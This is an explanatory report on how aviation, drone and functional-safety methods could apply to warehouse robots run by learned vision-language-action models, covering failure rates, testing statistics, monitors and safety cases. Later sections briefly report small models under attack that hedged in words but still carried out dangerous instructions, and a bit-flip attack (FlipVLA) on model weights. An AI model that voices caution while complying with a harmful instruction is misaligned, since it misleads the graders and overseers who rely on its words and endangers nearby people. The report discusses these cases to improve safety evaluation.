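The FAA counts ground crew among the people at risk, and they are roughly equivalent to a picker working near a robot. Aviation investigators class a broken collarbone as a serious injury, which would make the hypothetical warehouse robot's braking failure hazardous. The robot meets two people an hour and fails to brake for one person in ten million, which is 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> failures an hour. The FAA may accept up to three times the target rate for a hazardous failure, so the robot would just pass. A braking circuit that just met the robot standard's limit of 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup> failures an hour would fail.

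### One function, from rating to software

In cloud, the two pilots cannot see the horizon, so each relies on a main screen to tell whether the wings are level. The manufacturer first rates how serious each possible failure of these screens would be. One blank screen is fairly mild because the other still works. Both screens showing the same wrong angle is catastrophic because the pilots could roll the aircraft into a dive while believing they were flying level.

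Each screen therefore gets its own sensors and computer. Suppose each set gives a wrong angle without warning once in 100,000 hours. If the two sets fail independently, both will go wrong in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10<sup>−5</sup> × 10<sup>−5</sup> = 10<sup>−10</sup>), which is ten times better than the target.

The maker then looks for anything that could make both sets fail at once, such as a lightning strike, a shared power supply or a bug in software that both computers run. The multiplication does not cover a shared bug, and nobody can test every state of a complex system. The FAA instead expects "development assurance", a planned programme of checks to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. Because losing both sets would be catastrophic, developers must meet the level A objectives.

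One objective concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose the warehouse robot has a rule to brake if it is moving, its scanner detects an obstacle, and it is not docking at its charger. At level C, one test that triggers the brakes is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the rule does not trigger them. Level A requires at least four tests, to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. A VLA model has hardly any rules of this kind. Testing it with a single photograph could run nearly all of its code, but the tester would learn almost nothing about how it would respond to the next photograph.

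A comparison circuit in the cockpit warns the pilots if their screens disagree. If the circuit fails silently, nobody will know until they need it. The FAA accepts a limit for hidden failures like this: the failure rate multiplied by the hours the failure could go unnoticed should not exceed one in 1,000. If the circuit fails once in 100,000 hours, something has to test it at least every 100 hours. A self-test whenever the aircraft powers up would easily meet this requirement.

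Finally, the maker checks its assumptions about the pilots. The warning has to appear when needed, and pilots have to recognise it and have a realistic chance of responding correctly in time. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so makers consult pilots and other specialists and sometimes run simulator or flight tests. If pilots cannot reasonably do what the design requires, the maker has to change the system or the task.

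Functional insufficiencies are harder to fit into aviation's framework. The FAA defines a failure as something that stops a part from working as intended, so a scanner that could never detect black overtrousers has not failed. That limitation would count as a mistake in the requirements or design. Development assurance should catch the mistake, but nobody assigns it a probability.

### Electronic attacks get a separate process

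The FAA's safety assessment includes outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but expressly excludes sabotage. Manufacturers deal with hacking through an "airworthiness security process". DO-326A in the United States and its European equivalent, ED-202A, describe this process.

The security team takes its severity ratings from the safety assessment. If wrong angles on both screens would be catastrophic after a hardware fault, they would be catastrophic after a hack too. The team then traces the routes an attacker could use, such as the passengers' wireless network or a mechanic's laptop, and judges how difficult each would be to exploit, much as the FDA asks device makers to rate exploitability. Attacks with more severe effects must be harder to carry out. If a route is too easy, the maker adds barriers, then confirms that they do not create new ways for the aircraft to fail.

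This process covers malware and forged data, but not physical attacks or radio jamming. Other rules deal with bombs and hijackers, for example by requiring reinforced cockpit doors and passenger screening. This division works reasonably well for airliners because airports control who gets near them. In a warehouse, the electronic process might not cover a laser aimed at a robot's scanner, and there might be no equivalent of airport security to prevent it.

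American requirements for protection against hacking still vary by aircraft. The FAA adds "special conditions" when it approves designs with connectivity that its ordinary rules do not cover. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed replacing these with standard rules for airliners, engines and propellers. But in June 2026 the FAA was still issuing special conditions and had not sent a final rule to the White House for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, added a general requirement for protection against hacking to its airliner rules in 2020. Since February 2026, EU law has also required airlines and maintenance companies to manage their own information-security risks.

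Regulators can treat a security flaw as a safety defect even if nobody has exploited it. In February 2026 the FAA ordered owners of certain Bombardier aircraft to fit locks to network connections, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). The order was an airworthiness directive, which the FAA also uses for cracked metal and faulty valves.

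### How quickly a hostile cause can grow

Interference with satellite navigation shows why regulators are wary of assigning attacks a fixed rate. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that can make an aircraft miscalculate its position. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, gives 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. An assessor who assumed in 2021 that the rate would hold would have been wrong by a factor of two within four years, and airliners stay in service much longer than that.

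The signal-loss figures come from data that aircraft broadcast automatically, so they do not depend on how diligently crews file reports. Between 2023 and 2025, reports of jamming grew by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, while the measured rate of signal loss grew by 43%. Some of the faster growth in reports may reflect better reporting. However, spoofing does not always cause signal loss, so the signal-loss figures could miss part of a real increase.

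IATA blames military forces for most of the deliberate interference that disrupts civil aviation. These forces are often trying to stop drones or missiles that use the same signals as airliners. No study of an airliner's own weaknesses could have predicted the increase in interference, because it depended on where wars broke out. The effects also spread beyond the usual regions. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reports a disruption on 9 November. Dutch airspace was not among the 49 regions that EASA (2026) listed as the most affected in the 30 days to 25 November.

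Airliners can navigate without satellites, and EASA considers it safe for them to do so. But the effects of interference can last after an aircraft leaves the affected area, since receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover. Interference can also come at a bad time. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026).

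IATA's risk assessment puts jamming and spoofing in the same model as solar storms and signals that bounce off buildings. All four can give pilots poor position data, and many of the same precautions help, such as cross-checking against radio beacons on the ground. The same reasoning applies to the sunlight and lasers that can blind a robot's scanner.

### Did terrain warnings cut deaths by 90%?

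False position data can also disable a safeguard. Ground-proximity warning systems alert pilots to pull up when a working aircraft is about to fly into the ground. IATA warns that interference can make modern versions give false alarms or none, and EASA wants airlines to report any sudden climbs that result.

Failure-First says, without giving data, that these systems reduced deaths in such crashes by over 90%. It uses them to argue that robot makers should install imperfect monitoring of the surroundings now instead of waiting for something better. Crashes of this kind have become much rarer among large airliners since the 1970s, when the United States first required the equipment. But over the same period, air traffic controllers gained automatic low-altitude alerts, navigation improved and airlines changed their training. To isolate the effect of the warnings, a researcher would need crash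 rates for similar aircraft on similar routes with and without them. The 90% figure may be roughly right for the overall decline, but Failure-First has not shown that the warnings caused it.

The history still partly supports its argument. The first systems had no map of the terrain and mainly measured the height above whatever was directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet with one of these systems hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia about 12 seconds after the warning began, killing 159 people. Later systems added a terrain database and looked ahead. This gave pilots more time, but it also made the warnings depend on knowing the aircraft's position, which made the system more vulnerable to spoofing.

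### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high relative to the airflow. The software responded to the data as its designers intended, but it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

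Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, which set the limit at one per 100,000 flight hours. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the rules would have prohibited any design in which a single failure, such as one faulty sensor, could cause it.

The lower rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail without reproducing the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the same false readings also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Each time the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could start again a few seconds later. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond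 in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Late in development, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

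The approval therefore covered MCAS activating by itself, but only when pilots had little else to deal with. The most likely cause of such an activation would also set off several alarms. Neither a stricter numerical limit for major failures nor a security review would have corrected this mistake. A security team that used Boeing's severity ratings would have protected MCAS only to the level required for a major hazard.

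The FAA had another chance to act after the first crash. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. In the redesigned version, MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each event, and pilots can always overpower it.

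Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification, and the FAA's 2024 guidance places more emphasis on documenting how systems fail and how long pilots take to respond. Robot makers make similar assumptions about how people react to failures. The original injury estimate for the warehouse fleet assumed that half the people in a robot's path get clear when the brakes fail. If shelves block their way and nobody gets clear, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 people injured a year. An assessor following the FAA's approach would want evidence that half the people get clear, and would expect the maker to change the robot if there was none.

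### What happens after the design is approved

Approving an airliner's design is the first of several controls. The factory needs approval to build it, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. Airlines need an operating certificate, pilots train for each type of aircraft they fly and take regular tests, and authorised mechanics follow an approved maintenance schedule. Regulators can order changes to aircraft already in service.

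Each control addresses different mistakes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The approved design included four bolts to hold the panel in place. Investigators found that Boeing's factory had delivered the aircraft without them, so reviewing the drawings again would not have revealed the problem.

Several of these controls also failed before the crash in Indonesia. A repair shop in Florida had wrongly calibrated the sensor, and there is no evidence that the airline's mechanics properly tested its installation when they fitted it. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same trouble with MCAS and switched off the motor that moved the tail. Their report left out important details, including the shaking control column, so the mechanics had less information to diagnose the fault and the next crew got little warning.

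In the EU, people such as pilots and mechanics must report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, even if nobody was hurt. Airlines were reporting so much navigation jamming that EASA now advises that they need not submit cases that had no effect on safety. It gives this advice because automatic broadcasts from aircraft already show where jamming happens. EASA still wants a report of every spoofing event, because these events continue to reveal new effects. Robot regulators could similarly let fleets log routine emergency stops automatically and ask staff to describe anything unfamiliar.

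Aviation's overall safety record is very good, although the controls do not prevent every crash. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, about one for every 4.8 million flights.

### Drones and the people below them

A drone with no one aboard mainly endangers people on the ground and in other aircraft. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which regulators in Europe and elsewhere use to assess many of the riskier drone flights. The assessment covers a planned operation, so requirements for the same drone can differ from place to place.

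The operator first finds a ground risk class from the number of people below and the drone's size and maximum speed, which affect how large an area it would hit and with how much energy. Under the 2024 edition, a drone up to one metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second gets class 5 over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, class 3 over countryside with 30, and class 1 if the operator keeps everyone not involved in the flight out of the area. A parachute can lower the class by one or two if the operator has enough evidence that it makes an impact less dangerous.

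The operator combines the result with the risk of hitting another aircraft to get one of six assurance levels. At the lower levels, operators can declare that they meet many of the requirements. As the level rises, they need more evidence and eventually checks by an outside body. Each step up cuts how often the operator may lose control of the drone by roughly a factor of ten, reaching about once in 10,000 flight hours at level IV.

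The same logic could apply to the invented warehouse. A robot that works at night in a locked building would need less safety evidence than the same robot working among pickers, and one running during an open day with children would need more. But average occupancy is a better guide to risk for a drone falling at random than for a robot in an aisle, because even a nearly empty warehouse may have its only picker kneeling in the robot's path. SORA also bases its ground-risk targets on deaths, so a robot regulator that copied them would not account for non-fatal injuries such as a broken collarbone.

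### Where rules for learned components stand

EASA is still developing its rules for AI. EASA (2026) describes four levels, based on how the AI relates to its human user. Level 0 AI processes information without influencing decisions, level 1 assists people, and level 2 takes decisions or actions under human oversight. Level 3 can operate with little or no human intervention. The warehouse robot's VLA model is closest to level 3, since nobody approves each movement.

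In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover levels 1 and 2 and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and level 3, and took comments until August. While the rules are being finished, EASA has already applied its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions.

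The proposals add evidence about training to the usual checks. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent them, and test how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. EASA acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe a learned model's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, as they do for conventional aircraft software. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

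Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA intends, for now, to keep AI out of the most critical functions and to ban safety-related systems from learning in operation. Developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Pilots' objection to automation they cannot understand is hard to dismiss after the 737 MAX crashes, though they also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

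Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no systems at level 2 or the lower half of level 3 before 2035. If that timetable holds, warehouses will have years of experience with robots that make their own decisions before airliners carry comparable systems. Robot regulators can borrow EASA's questions about data and operating conditions, but aviation has no approved example of a highly autonomous learned system.

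### Many makers, fast updates and untrained bystanders

Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so regulators can work with the same engineers for years. Robots come from many companies, including start-ups, and integrators then add tools and software. A regulator would need far more specialists to examine every combination of robot, tools and software as closely as an airliner, and the FAA struggled to oversee even one well-known company. The regulator could closely examine only the combinations that could do the most harm, but it would still depend on makers to rate that harm honestly.

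Speed is another difficulty. The 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing changed the software and the FAA reviewed it. A robot maker can send new model weights to 500 robots overnight. If every update took 20 months, owners would keep running models with known faults, including security flaws. But an overnight update leaves no time for the kind of review that might have caught the change to MCAS.

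Robot regulators also cannot assume that the people nearby know what to do. After an accident, an airline can make its pilots practise the correct response in a simulator. Nobody can do that for a delivery driver entering the warehouse for the first time, or for a child at an open day. They may not understand warnings that a trained crew would, so regulators should give a robot's maker less credit than an aircraft maker for assuming that people will intervene.

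The robot maker's job is easier than the aircraft maker's in one respect. An airliner, like a pacemaker, has to keep working after a failure, so it needs many backup systems. A low, wheeled robot can usually just stop, which makes a strict target for collisions easier to meet than it would be in the air.

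## What can be shown about a robot controlled by a learned model?

Engineers can gather strong evidence that a robot will brake, stay below a set speed and limit the force of its arm, because conventional circuits can enforce those limits whatever its learned model outputs. They can show much less about the actions the model selects, such as where to put a box. Ordinary testing would take years to demonstrate the failure rates that safety standards require, and a software update can invalidate much of that evidence.

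### Why a neural network has no fixed failure rate

Engineers can predict how often laser diodes will wear out because diodes fail independently and at about the same rate in one warehouse as in another. They also know exactly what a diode should do, so they can tell when it has failed.

A VLA model is different in all these respects. All 500 robots run the same model, so their failures are not independent. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that many trained models always give the same output for the same input. Much of the apparent randomness in the failures comes from what the robots encounter. If the model mishandles every pallet that leans by more than three degrees, its failure rate depends on how often pallets lean that far, which could be ten times as often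 in a damp warehouse as in a dry one.

A strict development process is the usual way to deal with ordinary bugs. It helps less with a machine-learning model because, as Khlaaf explains, the model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An assessor could check every line of the training code and still not know where the robot will put a box when someone says "somewhere out of the way".

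Adding a second, differently trained model may help, but both models can fail for the same reason, such as a crushed carton hidden on the far side of a pallet. Engineers therefore cannot calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their error rates, as they would for independent parts.

Random hardware faults are a smaller worry than deliberate attacks. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text cites research that found neural networks fairly insensitive to random memory errors. The FlipVLA attack did so much damage by changing a few bits because the attackers chose which ones.

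### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose testers run the robots for n hours without a dangerous failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−rn</sup>. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the testers can be 95% confident that r is below 3/n.

A target of 10<sup>−7</sup> dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between performance levels d and e, therefore requires 30 million hours without a failure (3 / 10<sup>−7</sup>). The 500 warehouse robots would need 15 years at their actual two million hours a year, or about seven years if they all ran nonstop. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

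Few robot makers have nearly this much experience. Agility Robotics has logged more than 65,000 hours with its humanoids, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if nothing went wrong in those hours, they would only show that the rate of dangerous failures is below about one in 22,000 hours. Agility's earlier models had to work behind barriers, so their hours provide little evidence about its new Digit 5, which the company designed to work near people without barriers.

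Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, did the same calculation for driverless cars in 2016. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven almost that far by June 2026, but it had changed its software many times over those miles.

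Each change weakens the earlier evidence because the new version may behave differently from the one tested. If the warehouse robots get new model weights every month, each version runs for about 167,000 hours. A month without a dangerous failure shows only that the rate is below 1.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, which is 180 times the target. The maker could combine the hours from different months by assuming that no update made the robot worse, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

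Evidence about the braking circuit remains valid as long as the update doesn't change the circuit. The maker can also turn every reported incident into a test and run all the tests on each new version. This would catch old mistakes that return, but could easily miss new ones.

### Searching for rare failures

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues developed the method that DNV, a Norwegian certification company, recommends for concentrating tests where failures are likely (*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, 2026).

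To estimate how often the warehouse robot topples a stack, engineers can start with a simulator and an estimate of how common each kind of stack is. After each simulated test, they update a statistical model that predicts the boundary between stacks that stand and stacks that fall. The next test is usually near that boundary, where the prediction is uncertain, but some tests are chosen at random in case stacks also fall where the model predicts they will stand.

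The engineers then run a larger set of tests that mixes stacks from the dangerous region with stacks in their normal proportions. Dangerous stacks are more common in this mixture than in normal use, so they correct for this by multiplying each failure by a weight. The weight is the probability of that situation in normal use divided by its probability in the tests.

For example, suppose 1% of the warehouse's stacks are unstable. The engineers run 10,000 tests, half with only unstable stacks and half with the normal mixture. About 5,050 tests involve an unstable stack, 50.5 times the normal number, so each failure in those tests has a weight of 1/50.5, or about 0.02. If the robot topples 101 of the unstable stacks, the weighted total is two, and the estimated failure rate is two in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary random tests, the engineers would expect only two failures, too few for a precise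 estimate.

A failure with a supposedly stable stack has a weight of 2 because the tests include only half the normal number of stable stacks. One such failure counts as much as about 100 failures with unstable stacks. The weighting keeps engineers from getting a reassuring result just because they focused their tests on the wrong stacks.

The last step is to calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate at a chosen level of confidence. Dietrich and colleagues tried this on two simulated systems, a car that had to brake behind another car and a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights. For the car, their limit approached the true failure rate of 0.845% much faster than the limit from ordinary random tests. For the drone, the true rate was about 1.37%, and after a million simulated flights the new method gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary tests.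 The drone gain was modest, partly because the search missed some of the places where the drone failed.

Both failure rates were around 1%, far above 10<sup>−7</sup>. The formula also includes a margin for uncertainty that remains even if no test fails. With half the tests aimed at the dangerous region, that margin is about 17/n at 95% confidence, where n is the number of tests, compared with 3/n for ordinary tests. Showing a failure rate below 10<sup>−7</sup> per test would take at least 172 million tests. So the method is better for finding and measuring failures than for proving that they almost never happen.

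At ten seconds per test, 1,000 processors could still run that many in about 20 days. The harder problem is that the result applies to the simulated robot. DNV acknowledges that the result depends on how well the simulator matches reality and on whether the engineers have the normal mixture right. If the simulator doesn't model cardboard softening, more tests won't show what happens when real cardboard softens.

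### Analysing unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can begin before the robot is built. Analysts use it to look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if every part works.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured picker, and the hazards that could cause them, such as an unstable box above an aisle. Next, they draw a diagram of what controls what. In the warehouse, the supervisor instructs the model, the model commands the wheels and arm, the braking circuit can overrule the model's driving, and the server can replace the model. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table lists these for the command to open the gripper.

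| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The model does not give it | The gripper stays closed on a picker's trapped finger |
| The model gives it in the wrong circumstances | The stack underneath is leaning |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The gripper opens before the box is fully on the shelf |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The gripper opens only partway, and the arm drags the box off the shelf as it withdraws |

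Finally, the analysts work out how each case could arise. The model might release a box onto a leaning stack because its cameras cannot see the crushed carton, because its training examples never showed a robot declining a request, or because an intruder has changed its weights. Whatever the cause, the maker needs a way to confirm that the stack is stable before the gripper opens. One analysis can therefore cover functional insufficiencies, misuse and attacks. This type of analysis could also have exposed the problem with the driverless forklift in Washington State, where the command to resume work was deadly because a person was under the forks.

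STPA suits a VLA model rather well. Staff can say millions of sentences, but the robot can only do a few things, such as drive, steer, lift, grip and let go, so the list of commands to analyse is short. There are many more circumstances to consider for those commands, and analysts can still miss one.

In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas write that some comparisons of STPA with older methods used systems that had already had an accident, which the analysts were not told about, and that only STPA found the cause. This is encouraging, though the claim comes from the method's own developers. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the maker could use it to learn that leaning stacks are dangerous, but not whether they will cause one injury a year or 100.

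### Narrowing the operating conditions

Makers can also reduce what they have to prove by limiting where and how the robot works. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" aircraft. In an example from Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, a maker might have good evidence for a mobile robot in a mapped warehouse aisle with the expected lighting, floors and foot traffic, but none for the same robot at a loading dock.

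Restricting people's access to a robot's work area can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the target is at most one collision in ten million hours. If two people cross the robot's path every hour, it can fail in at most one encounter in 20 million, and testers would need 60 million encounters without a failure to show this. Suppose instead that gates keep pickers out of aisles where robots are working, and someone slips through once every 50 hours. The robot can then fail in one encounter in 200,000, which takes 600,000 encounters without a failure to show. Ten test rigs that each staged one encounter a minute could finish in six weeks, compared with 11 years without the gates.

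Waymo's record suggests this approach can work outside a laboratory. Its taxis carry passengers only in areas the company has chosen and mapped, where they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

But a person or a system has to detect when the conditions no longer hold. An open gate is easy to detect, but a situation that was missing from the model's training data is much harder. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, simple limits on a model's inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in its training data, and classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

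### Limits that the model cannot override

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately verified component that overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to cross a limit. The warehouse robot's braking circuit is one. The maker could add others to cap the arm's force and the height at which the gripper may open.

If the robot has a monitor, the maker has to prove that a small circuit will stop the robot when the model drives it at people, rather than that the model almost never does so. Engineers can use the failure rates of the circuit's parts to calculate how often it fails. The Bureau of Indian Standards text favors a robust design around the model over improving the model alone. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes work for Hitachi on a safety architecture for industrial robots with AI-based controllers.

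Crude limits can prevent a learned controller from using much of its ability. A permanent cap of 0.75 metres per second would make the warehouse robot safer but halve its top speed. A better monitor sets the limit based on how quickly the robot can brake and how far away an obstacle is. The robot slows by about 1.125 metres per second every second, so it can stop within a distance d if its speed is no more than √(2 × 1.125 × d). That allows 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle is a metre away, 1.06 at half a metre and 0.75 at a quarter of a metre. This assumes that the obstacle stays still and the brakes respond instantly, so a real monitor would need to allow extra distance.

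The US Air Force has used a monitor on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and takes control from the pilot only when a crash is imminent. It has saved at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness, and nobody had to calculate how often pilots fail. But the monitor protects only against hitting the ground, and a robot's monitor would likewise protect only against the specific hazards it was built to detect.

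The next table applies limits on speed, force and position to the warehouse robot.

| Hazard | What the monitor detects | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives too fast towards a visible picker | A short distance and a high speed | Yes |
| The arm presses a hand against a shelf | Excessive force | Yes, it limits the injury |
| The gripper is about to release a box above 1.8 metres | Excessive height | Yes |
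| The robot drives at a picker in matt black overtrousers | No obstacle | No |
| The arm puts a box on a leaning stack below the height limit | Nothing unusual | No |
| The robot carries an open tub of very hot water past a picker | Nothing unusual | No |
| The robot packs the wrong medicine for a hospital | Nothing unusual | No |

*Failing Gracefully*, a paper on household robots, criticises safety methods that concentrate on collisions because they overlook hazards such as hot water, which weighs the same as cold and may spill even when the robot moves at a permitted speed. It proposes planning each movement on the assumption that something will fail. For the robot, its load and the load's contents, the planner estimates the chance of harming each nearby person or object and multiplies it by the severity of the harm. A robot carrying a bottle of hot water would then keep it well away from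 people. The planner still needs data showing that the water is hot, which a scanner that measures distance cannot provide.

A barcode check would prevent medication errors better than any limit on the robot's movement. A broken barcode reader could cause a patient to be poisoned, so the maker may need to treat the reader as a safety function, unlike in an ordinary warehouse.

A monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for robots in advance. If the warehouse robot is holding a box above a picker, cutting power to its gripper could drop the box on them.

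Safety depends on the sensors as much as on the limits. Claims Journal reports that Agility's Digit 5 uses AI algorithms and new sensors to recognise when people are near, and can then stop or sit down. If a stop depends on a learned detector, that neural network is part of the safety function, and the maker again has to show that a network rarely fails.

### Why reading the model's text is not enough

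Some safety tests grade only what a model writes. A model can write that it will be careful and then carry out a dangerous instruction, so a grader may mark the response as safe.

Failure-First graded 58 responses from two small models under attack and found that in 29 of them the model hedged in words but still complied. With so few responses, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 63% from sampling error alone. The models had no more than 1.7 billion parameters, compared with about seven billion for OpenVLA, and their "actions" were written plans that no robot carried out. The result shows that a model's words and actions can conflict, but it does not reliably indicate how often they do in current robots.

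Larger models probably have the same problem. Training a model to sound cautious does not necessarily change the movements it produces, and some VLA models produce movements without any text. Even an accurate description of an action, such as "Placing the box on the pallet", does not show whether the pallet is undamaged.

Testers therefore need to record what the robot does. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measures such as the share of actions that are unsafe, whether a system waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. In the warehouse, testers could also record where the robot leaves each box and check an hour later that the box is still there. Automating such judgements can be difficult. Failure-First tried a small model for grading actions and concluded that it was not good enough.

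### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Since each method covers only some hazards, the maker has to explain how the evidence fits together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires one for autonomous vehicles that operate without human supervision. Makers have to address long lists of hazards and common mistakes, or justify leaving some out, and an independent assessor checks their work. The standard does not set a minimum mileage.

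For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that the risk to trained staff in this warehouse is tolerable. The maker could support the part about collisions with the braking circuit's failure rate, stopping tests on the warehouse floor and the gates that keep pickers out. For falling boxes, it could cite the STPA results, the height limit and the search for rare failures among unstable stacks. The evidence on falling boxes would be much weaker, and the argument should make this clear to a reviewer.

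UL 4600 also requires makers to keep checking their assumptions after the vehicle enters service. The original estimate of 0.2 injuries a year was based on each robot encountering two people an hour. If the fleet's logs record six encounters an hour, the estimate rises to 0.6, and the maker has a reason to act before anybody is hurt.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how much safety can depend on an assumption. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi then pulled over as designed, dragging her about six metres. Moving out of traffic after a crash is usually sensible, but only if nobody is under the car. If Cruise's engineers had written that condition into their safety argument, a reviewer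 could have asked how the car would detect a person underneath it.

Driverless vehicles also show how hard it is to turn a risk target for a whole machine into targets for its learned parts. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers data quality, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the standard assumes someone has already translated the vehicle's risk target into measurable requirements for the AI, and that this has not been done for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

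Suppose a camera system takes ten images a second and misses a person in 1% of them. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that it misses the same person ten times in a row is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>. If the misses all involve the one person in 100 who wears dark clothing, it will miss that person in every image. The error rate is 1% in both cases, but the robot is likely to hit someone only in the second. Meeting a requirement to miss people in no more than 1% of images is therefore weak evidence that the robot will avoid collisions.

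A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A robot maker that wants to start selling also has a reason to believe its own safety case, so the independent assessor needs enough time and expertise to challenge it.

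### Where ISO/IEC's work on AI stands

TR 5469 contains advice but no binding requirements. It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. It sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function. At level A1, AI can make decisions within the safety system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, separation and control of its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function at all. (Other levels cover uses such as diagnostics and design tools.)

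TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards, and Class II with additional methods. Class III has no known adequate methods, so the report offers a way to use it only at level D. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives an example of level D. An AI system helps operators understand where leaking hydrogen may spread, while a separate conventional system handles emergency shutdown.

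The warehouse robot is harder to classify. Its maker could argue for level D because the braking circuit is separate from the VLA model. But TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a VLA model does this whenever it chooses a route through a busy aisle. If an assessor put the model in level C and Class III, the maker would have no recognised way to show that it was safe enough.

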